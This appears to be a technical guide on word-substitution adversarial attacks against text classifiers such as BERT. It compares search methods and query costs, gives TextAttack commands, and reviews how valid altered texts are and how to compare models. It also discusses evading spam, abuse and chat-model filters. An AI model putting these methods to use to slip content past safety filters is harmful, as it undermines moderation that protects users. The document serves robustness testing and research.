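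Greedy search with word ranking needs at most about 91 queries for the same text: one for the original, ten to measure the effect of deleting each word, and 80 to try eight substitutes in each of ten positions. A text of 20 words has about 12 quintillion altered versions, but the maximum rises only to 181 queries.

Plain greedy search retests all the remaining positions after every change. It needs up to 80 queries in the first round, 72 in the second and so on, for a total of up to 440, plus one for the original text. The total grows with the square of the text's length.

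Both methods save queries by ignoring most combinations. A greedy search can easily miss two substitutions that flip the label together but each have little effect alone.

### Which search method to choose

Many researchers who proposed a new search method, including TextFooler's inventors, also changed the substitutes or constraints. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the search method from the effect of these other changes. They built three search spaces, each with a fixed source of substitutes (counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet or WordNet) and fixed constraints. All three spaces required a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word and set the similarity thresholds at 0.9. They then ran every search method in every space.

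The researchers attacked BERT and an LSTM on 500 film reviews, 1,000 much longer Yelp reviews, and 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard test of natural language inference. The table shows their results for BERT in the WordNet space. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

| Search method | Film reviews: success | Queries | Yelp reviews: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
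| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 71 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Plain greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Search methods that used more queries generally had higher success rates, though the gain varied greatly. On the film reviews, PSO used about seven times as many queries as beam search and did no better, but on the Yelp reviews its success rate was almost eight percentage points higher. Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, its average advantage over beam search was 1.2 points, nearly all of it from Yelp.

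The genetic algorithm is harder to recommend. It used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. It beat the ranked search that TextFooler uses in most cases, which fits the earlier finding that it was the better search under equal conditions, but it needed about 35 times as many queries on the Yelp reviews in the table.

Ranking the words made little difference in the WordNet space, where taking them in random order worked almost as well. It mattered much more with HowNet's substitutes, where ranking by deletion flipped 92% of BERT's predictions on Yelp, compared with 72% for the random order. Ranking with the model's gradients takes fewer queries but needs white-box access. Yoo and colleagues found that black-box rankings succeeded at least as often in 12 of the 15 combinations.

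PWWS weights each word's importance by how much its best substitute can hurt the model's prediction. It must try the substitutes before the main search begins, which offsets much of the reduction in queries from ranking words first. It made more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations, and its success rate was 2.5 percentage points lower on average.

The search space had a larger effect than the search method. For BERT on Yelp, attacks that ranked words by deletion succeeded on 34% of reviews with embedding neighbours, 54% with WordNet and 92% with HowNet. Within each space, the best and worst search methods differed by at most 24 percentage points. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing recipes directly because they differ in their constraints as well as their search methods.

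Yoo and colleagues also tested query caps of up to 3,000 per text for the film reviews and SNLI and up to 20,000 for Yelp. On both kinds of review, the ranked searches did best under low caps, but plain greedy and beam search overtook them as the cap rose. On SNLI, ranking often used more queries than it saved. With embedding neighbours, plain greedy search needed an average of 7 queries per success, compared with 22 for ranking by deletion.

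Beam search is the recommended method for texts of a sentence or two. Greedy search with word ranking is more practical for longer texts or when time is short. If the texts are long and the tester can make many queries, beam search and PSO give the highest success rates. Beam search also changes fewer words, which helps testers who plan to read the results. On Yelp reviews whose predicted label every method had changed, beam search replaced 4.5% of the words when substitutes came from WordNet, compared with 9.4% for greedy search with words ranked by deletion.

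The choice of search also affects how robust a model appears. With the same substitutes and constraints, PSO's success rate against BERT on Yelp reviews was about 21 percentage points higher than that of ranking by deletion, which takes less computation. At least a fifth of the reviews thus had an adversarial example that ranking by deletion missed. A developer who tests a retrained model only with ranking by deletion could mistake such misses for robustness.

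These experiments used models from 2018 or earlier and allowed many more queries than a live service might. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) limited attackers to ten queries per text on eight datasets, which included spam, toxic messages and disinformation. TextFooler and PWWS flipped no predictions on seven of the datasets and 0.2% of predictions on the eighth. DeepWordBug flipped 8.1% on one dataset. Ten queries aren't enough to rank the words of a text longer than ten words, so a service that blocks rapid, repeated requests could stop these attacks without making its model more robust.

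Na and colleagues' own method uses a substitute model to guide a text generator, then submits one altered text without querying the target beforehand. It succeeded on 54.6% of texts in one dataset of sensitive information but on only 0.7% in one spam dataset. The method keeps the first half of the original and writes a new second half, so a changed prediction may sometimes be correct, for example when a spam message is no longer spam after the rewrite.

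### Running an attack from the command line

The package page that Morris and colleagues maintain gives this command for running TextFooler on 100 film reviews:

```
textattack attack --recipe textfooler --model bert-base-uncased-mr --num-examples 100
```

To run an attack from the command line with TextAttack, users specify a recipe, one of the toolkit's pretrained classifiers and the number of texts to attack. TextAttack loads the matching dataset automatically. To try a single sentence, users replace the number of texts with `--interactive` and type the sentence in. To attack their own classifier, they write a short Python file that loads it and pass the filename to `--model-from-file`.

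A tester can also specify the components one by one. This command combines WordNet synonyms with a beam search of width four:

```
textattack attack --model lstm-mr --num-examples 100 \
  --goal-function untargeted-classification \
  --transformation word-swap-wordnet \
  --constraints repeat stopword part-of-speech \
  --search-method beam-search^beam_width=4
```

The caret introduces a setting, here the beam width. The 2020 paper used a colon instead, so commands copied from it need correcting.

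TextAttack's tutorial ran TextFooler on 100 film reviews in October 2021, against a classifier it had just trained. For each review, the log shows the label and score before and after the attack, such as "Positive (98%) --> Negative (52%)", then the original and altered texts, and then a running count of successes, failures and skipped reviews.

The third review, which compares a film to a reunion of the Baader-Meinhof gang, is logged as "Negative (85%) --> [SKIPPED]" because the classifier had already mislabelled this positive review. The thirtieth, about "a soul-stirring documentary", is the only one marked "[FAILED]", because TextFooler tried and failed to flip its label. The log ends with a summary.

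| Line in the summary | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successful attacks | 83 | The label flipped |
| Number of failed attacks | 1 | No change that TextFooler tried flipped the label |
| Number of skipped attacks | 16 | The classifier was already wrong |
| Original accuracy | 84.0% | Clean accuracy, 84 of 100 |
| Accuracy under attack | 1.0% | 1 of 100 |
| Attack success rate | 98.81% | 83 of 84 |
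| Average perturbed word % | 13.68% | Two or three words in a typical review |
| Average num. words per input | 18.45 | Length of the reviews |
| Avg num queries | 80.13 | Cost per review in queries |

The individual entries, unlike the summary, show that all 100 reviews were positive. The classifier labelled 84 of them correctly and the 16 skipped ones negative. The test set is probably sorted by label, and the run took its texts from the start. The 1% accuracy under attack therefore applies only to positive reviews, and negative ones may be easier or harder to flip. A random sample of the test set would have included both.

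Reading the altered texts is just as useful. The attack turned "unexpected twists" into "unwanted tendrils" and "one of the best looking" films into "one of the strictest looking". Both count as successes in the summary, although a reader might not consider either a faithful paraphrase.

### Time and computing cost

The tutorial's run took 54 seconds on a single graphics processor. The first review took 22 of those seconds, probably because the software had to load the sentence encoder and other resources. The progress bar then showed 36 minutes remaining, so it's worth letting a run process several texts before abandoning it as too slow.

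Attacks that use population-based searches on long texts can take days. When Morris and colleagues tested their recipes in 2020, they used 1,000 texts from most datasets but only 100 from IMDB, a set of long film reviews. Some attacks, including the genetic algorithm and PSO, needed more than four days for 1,000 IMDB reviews, or nearly six minutes each.

Most of this time is spent running neural networks. The target model must score each candidate, and a sentence encoder or language model may need to check it too. Population-based searches often return to a text they have already tried, so TextAttack saves the model's output and the results of the constraint checks for every text it examines. This caching made the Alzantot genetic attack five times faster.

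In their design paper, Morris and colleagues counted how many model queries caching avoided when they attacked 100 texts with BERT as the target model. The genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries per text, of which 736 were repeats answered from the cache and 293 reached the model. PSO averaged 3,745 queries per text, of which 3,080 were answered from the cache and 665 reached the model.

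The `--parallel` option gives each graphics processor a different text. Four processors can make a large run almost four times as fast, but attacking a single long text takes as long as before.

A remote model is harder to speed up because the service may limit how many queries it accepts. At ten queries a second, attacking 1,000 Yelp reviews would take between six and seven hours with ranking by deletion, 11 days with beam search and more than a month with PSO, based on the average query counts that Yoo and colleagues measured in the WordNet space. These estimates exclude any savings from caching and use averages from successful attacks. Failed attacks often take longer because the search continues until no options remain. A trial run on about 20 randomly chosen texts gives a better estimate for a particular model.

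## Checking that the altered texts are valid

In the test data for Morris and colleagues' reevaluation of text attacks, one review calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT labelled it negative. When TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", BERT labelled the review positive with a score of 99.8%. The attack software counts this as a success, but "just memorable" is more positive than "hardly memorable", so the new label is arguably correct. An attack that makes many such changes will have a high success rate even against a model that labels every text correctly.

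### Four requirements

Morris and colleagues divide validity into four requirements. They illustrate them with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Requirement | What it demands | A version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
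| Overlap | Few characters differ | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect a change | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The last version keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader might well notice "gonna", which Shakespeare never used. Software can measure overlap exactly, for example by counting single-character edits. Checking the other three requirements takes human readers or an imperfect substitute for them.

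Not all attacks are designed to meet all four. Attacks that misspell words don't require correct grammar, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences don't require overlap. Synonym attacks such as TextFooler are supposed to meet all four, but TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick", and "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction".

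### What human raters and a grammar checker found

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would choose. Morris and colleagues tested such claims for TextFooler against BERT and for Alzantot's genetic attack against an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples at random and collected ten ratings of each from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers saw both passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

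The researchers proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well short of 4. Because the two attacks had different targets, the gap between their scores is weak evidence of which attack is better. The workers also disagreed a good deal, with the most popular of the five answers receiving only about five of the ten votes on average.

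LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people almost never make, such as "can't compares". Across 3,115 altered texts, it found 294 cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, compared with 20 in the originals. When a model fails on such a text, the cause may be the odd grammar rather than the synonym.

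To test whether TextFooler's altered film reviews raised suspicion, the researchers mixed them with real ones and asked workers to tell them apart. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook 43% of the altered reviews for real ones and 19% of the real reviews for altered ones.

### TFAdjusted, a stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that matched human judgement. Workers first rated pairs of words on whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From these ratings, the researchers set the minimum cosine similarity between word embeddings at 0.9; TextFooler's minimum is 0.5. Keeping that fixed, they generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 examples at each. At 0.98, workers on average judged that the meaning was preserved.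 This threshold applies to a BERT sentence encoder, so it isn't on the same scale as TextFooler's cutoff for the Universal Sentence Encoder.

The researchers created TFAdjusted by applying both thresholds in TextFooler and adding LanguageTool to reject new grammatical errors. They did not change the search method. The table compares TextFooler and TFAdjusted as attacks on BERT. MNLI, like SNLI, is a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and the researchers collected no ratings for either dataset.

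| Dataset | Meaning preserved, TextFooler | Meaning preserved, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. TFAdjusted's texts were also harder to spot; workers told them apart from real reviews 58.8% of the time. Most of the fall came from the word threshold. Removing only that constraint raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Removing the sentence threshold raised it to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points.

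The share of short film reviews that had a valid adversarial example could be higher or lower than 10.6%. A set of examples with an average rating of 4 can still include some bad ones. The thresholds also reject some good ones, because people accept some substitutes whose similarity scores are well below the cutoff.

### What the automatic checks miss

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used WordNet to classify the 26,600 word replacements that PWWS had made in 4,140 news stories to fool BERT. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75% were synonyms of a different sense of the word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would be a correct substitute, but WordNet also offers "urge", from the sense in which a travel agent recommends something. The 20% figure is rough because a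 program decided which sense each word had. It probably also understates the share of acceptable replacements, since some synonyms from a neighbouring sense may read perfectly well.

The other sources of substitutes did worse by this standard. A word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings included, on average, about one WordNet synonym, counting synonyms for any sense of the word. BERT's top 30 suggestions included even fewer synonyms and occasionally contained an antonym.

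Constraints are supposed to remove the bad candidates, and Chiang and Lee tested three of them:

- Word-embedding similarity separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly but was poor at separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms. It also scored other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", as more similar than true synonyms.
- The Universal Sentence Encoder gave sentences with antonyms about the same similarity scores as sentences with synonyms. Even when the researchers swapped in random common words, the score mostly stayed above 0.80, while attacks often set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower.
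- LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms. In 1,039 correct sentences, the researchers changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to make them ungrammatical, and the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors.

These results cast doubt on the finding by Morris and colleagues that TFAdjusted added no grammatical errors. Its high word-similarity threshold favours replacing a word with another form of the same word, which is often ungrammatical, and LanguageTool fails to catch these errors. The finding therefore shows only that TFAdjusted added no errors that LanguageTool can detect.

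TextFooler's sentence check also lets small changes add up, because it compares each version of the text with the previous version instead of the original. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) kept the attack's thresholds but compared every version with the original. The success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on news stories and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. Removing the sentence check altogether raised TextFooler's original success rates by less than four percentage points, so the published check had little effect.

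### Same meaning or same label

Hauser and colleagues also produced the lowest estimate of validity. They collected 100 word swaps from each of four attacks, showed each swap with its surrounding words to five people, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether it preserved the meaning. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. BAE received the lowest ratings even though it requires the highest sentence similarity of the four.

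They then counted an attack as valid only if all its swaps were valid. Let q be the share of valid swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. The estimated share of valid attacks is

Σ p(i) · qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, a text with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has about 6% and a text with three has just over 1%. Averaged over the number of words each attack changed, with a rating of 5 as the cutoff, the chance is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The paper therefore claims that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

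That figure comes from a formula, not from ratings of whole texts, and the formula assumes that one swap doesn't affect whether the next is acceptable. Hauser and colleagues think the errors make their estimate too generous, if anything. But their standard is stricter than necessary, since only the correct answer has to stay the same. If an attack changes "the actor" to "the plumber" in a glowing review, the meaning changes but the review is still positive.

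Studies that ask people to label the altered texts get far more favourable results. In *TextBugger* (2018), which introduced an attack that mainly misspells words, people gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people's accuracy on IMDB reviews was only 2% lower after its word swaps. The inventors of the attacks ran both studies, and a long review contains many clues to its sentiment, so the conditions favoured the attacks. Both results are compatible with low ratings for meaning, because a text can keep its label even when its meaning changes.

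In sentiment analysis, it may be enough for an altered text to keep its label. In fact-checking, it rarely helps to separate keeping the label from keeping the meaning, because a small change of meaning can make a true claim false. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, attacked classifiers that detect misinformation and propaganda, and on one fact-checking dataset they fooled BERT with every text. BLEURT, an automatic measure of meaning, gave their examples average scores between 0.68 and 0.86 out of 1, but human checkers found that only 11% had kept their meaning. The attacks had changed "a professional athlete" to "a professional maid" and "did not have a soundtrack" to "did include a soundtrack". The researchers attribute part of the gap to how BLEURT averages its scores over sentences. Their texts had about six sentences each, so the average could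 stay high even when one sentence had its meaning reversed, if the other five were unchanged.

### AdvGLUE, a test set that people checked

A tester can avoid repeating this work for every model by using altered texts that people have already checked. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built such a collection, AdvGLUE, from five GLUE tasks: sentiment, duplicate questions and three kinds of inference. They ran attacks including TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, PSO and SCPN against BERT, its successor RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models voting together. Then they filtered the successful examples in three stages:

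1. They kept an example only if it fooled all three targets.
2. They removed word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words. For attacks on whole sentences, they kept the versions with the highest automatic similarity scores.
3. Five workers labelled each remaining text. It stayed in if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original one.

Workers had to label at least 85% of 20 practice texts correctly to take part. Wang and colleagues added some hand-written examples and simple distractions, such as a random web address at the end of a question, without putting them through the filters. The final test set has 4,978 examples.

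Depending on the task, the filters removed between 86% and 96% of the successful examples on average. The figures in the paper's appendix don't support the abstract's claim that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Out of every 100 successful word-level examples for the sentiment task, about 62 were removed because they didn't fool the other models, and 16 because they changed too many words. The workers saw only the remaining 22 and rejected 12 of them. On the other tasks, they rejected between 58% and 71% of the examples they saw. These rejection rates are a better guide to validity than the 90% figure, because an example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be valid. However, they cover only texts that had already passed the limit on changed words.

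Rejection rates in the human check varied widely between attacks. On the sentiment task, workers rejected about 63% of TextFooler's examples but only 22% of TextBugger's, probably because people can still understand text with typing errors. Some rejections occurred because the texts were hard to label, not because the attacks were bad. Even on unaltered texts, individual workers chose the correct label only 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the task.

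Ten models, all from 2021 or earlier, scored poorly on the remaining examples. BERT's average score fell from 85.8 on the ordinary GLUE tasks to 33.7 on AdvGLUE, and RoBERTa's fell from 91.4 to 50.2. These two were expected to score low because the researchers had selected examples that models of the same kind got wrong. The results for models not used in the selection are more informative. DeBERTa, which had the highest AdvGLUE score, fell from 92.7 to 60.9, and ELECTRA fell from 93.2 to 41.7. Checking for validity therefore removes a large share of the apparent failures, but real ones remain.

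### Language models as validity judges

Because human ratings take time and money, researchers now often use a language model to judge whether altered texts are valid. In the tests published so far, the best of these judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a judge model decided whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to the originals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. The same study also reports robustness failures in chat models newer than BERT, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano.

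*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared two judge models with crowd workers on 529 pairs of reviews in which someone had edited what the text said about food or service. The better judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the majority of workers in 92% of pairs on whether each aspect of the review had stayed the same, about as often as a single worker agreed with the majority of the others. Under the study's rule for accepting an edit, both judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the pairs they accepted were correct, but they also rejected half of the correct edits.

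That 94% depends on the quality of the texts going in, and 83% of the edits in this study were correct. Suppose a judge with the same error rates examined 1,000 attack outputs of which only 11% were valid, the share that Lewoniewski and colleagues reported. It would accept 55 of the 110 valid texts and about 142 of the 890 invalid ones, so only 28% of the accepted texts would be valid. The real figure could be lower, because an attack selects texts that confuse a language model, and the judge is also a language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of chat models' replies performed close to chance under the conditions that attacks create, although such judges generally do well in ordinary validation tests.

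The overlap between judge and target also makes some results hard to interpret. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to label film reviews before and after five word-swap attacks on BERT. GPT-4o agreed with the correct label for 91.5% of the original reviews but only 61% to 66% of the altered ones, and it rated 28% to 38% of the altered ones as fluent. Either the attacks had changed the sentiment of many reviews, or they had fooled GPT-4o as well, and only human labels could show which.

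### Attackers who don't need natural text

On one view, the strict requirements make models look safer than they are, because they exclude clumsy texts that a real attacker would send. Someone trying to get a message past a filter has no reason to write elegantly. Morris and colleagues accept that different attackers face different constraints, and that their own requirements won't suit every case.

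How far the argument applies depends on who reads the text after the model processes it. A student who submits a plagiarised essay needs to fool both the plagiarism checker and the teacher, so grammar and non-suspicion both matter. In another case that Morris and colleagues discuss, people who download an illegal PDF may know that the uploader altered it to get past a filter and not care, as long as the content is intact. Spam falls between these cases, since customers will forgive bad spelling but must still understand the offer. If the filter protects a chat model, the text goes next to that model, so it can look like nonsense to people as long as the model still acts on it.

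In each case the attacker can drop some combination of grammar, overlap and non-suspicion, but must keep the content that made the text worth sending. The argument therefore supports a looser test of validity for spam, abuse and other filtered content, in which raters check only whether the text still deserves its original label. It doesn't justify counting "hardly memorable" and "just memorable" as the same review. It also doesn't apply when the tester wants to know how a model treats ordinary users, who don't write phrases like "a grates, lanky flick".

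### A procedure

The studies above suggest a check that a small team can run in a few days.

1. Draw at least 100 successful examples at random for each attack and dataset, as Morris and colleagues did. With 100 examples, the estimated share of valid texts can be off by about ten percentage points either way, and with 400 by about five. Mix in some unaltered texts to see how often raters reject those.
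2. Show each text on its own, without the original or the model's answer, and ask five people for the label. Count it as valid if at least four choose the original label, which is AdvGLUE's rule. For sentiment, a five-point scale will also pick up smaller shifts. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) used one for this purpose.
3. If the meaning must survive too, show other raters both versions with the changes highlighted, and ask whether the changes preserve the original meaning. Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings per example and required an average of 4 out of 5. They warn against asking whether the texts are "similar", because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words.
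4. Include a few items with obvious answers, and discard the work of raters who get them wrong. Hauser and colleagues used "sofa" and "couch" as a pair that should pass and "good" and "bad" as one that should fail. In their first trial many workers accepted "good" and "bad", so they added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence without meaning the same thing.
5. Where grammar matters, count the errors in the originals as well. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) separates errors that the attack introduced from those that were already there.

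A language model can screen a larger set of altered texts, but only after the team has measured its error rates on human-labelled output from the same attack.

The last step is to recompute the success rate. If the model classified C texts correctly, the attack flipped S of them, and a share v of the sampled examples is valid, then

valid success rate = v × S / C.

The earlier model got 900 of 1,000 texts right, and an attack made it get 720 of those wrong, a success rate of 80%. If raters accept 40 of 100 altered texts sampled from the 720, about 288 of the 720 are valid. Counting only valid texts lowers the success rate to 32% and raises accuracy under attack from 18% to about 61%. Given the sampling error, the valid success rate could be from about 24% to 40%. If raters also rejected 10% of the unaltered texts, some of the altered texts they rejected were probably valid too.

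The recomputed rate probably understates the model's weakness for another reason. An attack stops at the first change that flips the label, and if that change is invalid, a valid one might also have worked. To find out, the tester can write a constraint that blocks the kind of change the raters rejected and run the attack again on those texts.

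## Comparing models and reproducing results

Suppose one group reports that TextFooler flips 80% of a model's correct predictions, and another reports 70% for a different model. The second model may be more robust, but the groups may also have chosen different test texts, set different constraints, allowed different numbers of queries, trained their models differently or installed different versions of the software. Several of these differences can change a success rate by more than ten percentage points, and published results often differ in more than one of these ways.

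### Reproducing published attacks

When Morris and colleagues released TextAttack, they ran five of its recipes on the library's pretrained models and compared the success rates with those in the original papers. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each dataset except IMDB, where they used 100. The table shows nine of their 18 comparisons. SST-2 is another set of short film reviews.

| Attack | Target model | Dataset | Original paper | TextAttack |
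|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT | Short film reviews | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| TextFooler | BERT | News stories | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| BAE | BERT | Short film reviews | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| BAE | LSTM | IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8% |
| Genetic attack | LSTM | IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| PSO | BERT | SST-2 | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| PSO | BERT | SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM | News stories | 72.5% | 83.4% |

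Of all 18 pairs, nine agree to within three points, and seven differ by between about 10 and 24 points.

The genetic attack had the largest gap and the most convincing explanation for it. TextAttack's figure comes from a faster variant of Alzantot's algorithm with stricter constraints. The original version checked that a new word fit its context by comparing it with the previous altered version of the text, while the faster one compares it with the original word. Morris and colleagues therefore expected a lower success rate. The successful attacks also changed only 4.0% of the words, compared with 14.7% in the original paper, which is consistent with stricter constraints.

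For BAE, they point to how the target models were trained. The BAE paper's LSTMs use counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms close together, so swapping one synonym for another barely changes the model's input. TextAttack's LSTMs use GloVe, which are ordinary embeddings, and should be easier to fool with such swaps. This can't explain the 13-point gap on BERT, which uses neither set of embeddings. It is only partly convincing for the LSTMs, because BAE takes its substitutes from BERT and many of them aren't synonyms.

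PSO's success rate on SNLI is probably higher because the attack has more words to choose from. The original paper used three lists of HowNet substitutes, and TextAttack merges them into one so that the recipe works on any dataset.

Morris and colleagues don't explain the 15-point gap for TextFooler on IMDB or the 11-point gap for DeepWordBug. They used TextAttack's own pretrained models, so the target model differed from the original in all 18 comparisons. That difference alone may explain some of the gaps.

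Even results from the same research group can differ. In their reevaluation of text attacks, Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler's success rate against BERT on short film reviews was 86.6% in one experiment and 91.1% in another. With 1,000 texts in each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the set-up had probably changed.

### TextFooler and the genetic attack under equal constraints

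TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, but its constraints were also looser. To separate the effect of the search method from that of the constraints, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's constraints and again under TFAdjusted's stricter ones. They attacked BERT using 1,000 short film reviews.

| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
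|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | TextFooler's greedy search | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic algorithm did better under both sets of constraints, which reversed the published order. Its 3.9-point lead under TextFooler's constraints is larger than chance would normally produce with samples of this size, but its 1.4-point lead under TFAdjusted's constraints is not, so the two methods may be equally good there. The choice of constraints again mattered far more than the choice of search method.

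Morris and colleagues conclude that researchers should test new search methods separately from new constraints. The table also supports holding the number of queries fixed, because the genetic algorithm used 42 times as many queries as the greedy search under TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many under TFAdjusted's. A cap of a few hundred queries would stop many of the genetic algorithm's runs early and could put TextFooler ahead again.

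### TCAB and the effect of a query cap

*TCAB* is the largest collection of attack outputs discussed here, with 1,504,607 successful attacks. Its developers ran twelve attack implementations from TextAttack and OpenAttack on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They trained each model on six datasets, three for sentiment and three for abusive comments.

The collection is meant to help people recognise attacks. Its developers assume that many attackers will download a public tool instead of writing their own. If a website can detect which tool produced a message, its operators can learn something about the people behind a campaign of abuse or misinformation. The paper's baseline detectors distinguished altered from unaltered texts about 92% of the time. They identified the right attack about 67% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

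The attacks could make at most 500 queries per text. Morris and colleagues used five of the same attacks in their reproduction runs, and their printed recipes contain no query cap. The table compares the two sets of success rates, but the uncapped figures are for BERT alone, while the capped ones combine all three models.

| Attack | SST-2, no cap | SST-2, 500 queries | IMDB, no cap | IMDB, 500 queries |
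|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| TextFooler | 95% | 94% | 100% | 51% |
| BAE | 67% | 68% | 56% | 36% |
| PSO | 91% | 72% | 100% | 27% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 47% | 30% | 47% | 11% |

On the short SST-2 reviews, the three attacks that rank words before replacing them did about as well with a cap of 500 queries per review as without one, while PSO and the genetic attack did much worse. On the long IMDB reviews, all five did worse with the cap, which roughly halved TextFooler's success rate. On a 400-word review, TextFooler uses 400 of its 500 queries to rank the words before it tries any substitutes.

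The two studies also differ in their target models, texts and software versions, so the cap may not explain the whole difference. But the largest drops occur where a cap should matter most, in long texts and in searches that make many queries. Someone who compared the two IMDB figures for TextFooler without knowing about the cap could conclude that the models in TCAB were much more robust.

The collection also includes TextBugger from both TextAttack and OpenAttack. On IMDB, TextAttack's version succeeded 57% of the time and OpenAttack's 79%. TextAttack's version is black-box, and OpenAttack's was probably white-box, since the paper lists TextBugger under both kinds of access. An attack's name therefore doesn't identify it without the toolkit and settings.

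### Fresh attacks and fixed sets

A tester can compare models with the same attack in two ways. The first is to run the attack afresh on each model, so that the search adapts to that model's weaknesses. The second is to save one set of altered texts and test every model on it.

Fresh attacks on each model are closer to what a determined attacker would do. In TCAB, they succeeded in 61% of attempts on XLNet, 63% on BERT and 66% on RoBERTa. RoBERTa was fooled most often, although it had the highest clean accuracy on most of the datasets. However, each attack produces different texts for each model, and they may not be equally valid. When people labelled samples of the altered texts, 65.4% of those that had fooled RoBERTa kept their original label, compared with 68.9% for BERT and 68.6% for XLNet. Multiplying each success rate by the matching share removes most of the difference between the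 models, giving rough valid success rates of 43% for RoBERTa and BERT and 42% for XLNet.

Running a new attack against each model tests the models on different texts, because an attack skips texts the model already misclassifies. A weaker model may misclassify the hardest texts before any attack, so it is attacked only on easier ones. To avoid this, the tester can attack only texts that both models classify correctly, and also report accuracy under attack on the full test set.

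A fixed set of altered texts takes less computation to run, and people need to check the texts only once. But a set built against one model is unfair to that model. Suppose two equally robust models, A and B, each misclassify 300 of 1,000 altered texts, and 150 of these are the same for both. If a tester builds the set from the 300 texts that A misclassifies, A will get all of them wrong and B only half.

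| | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
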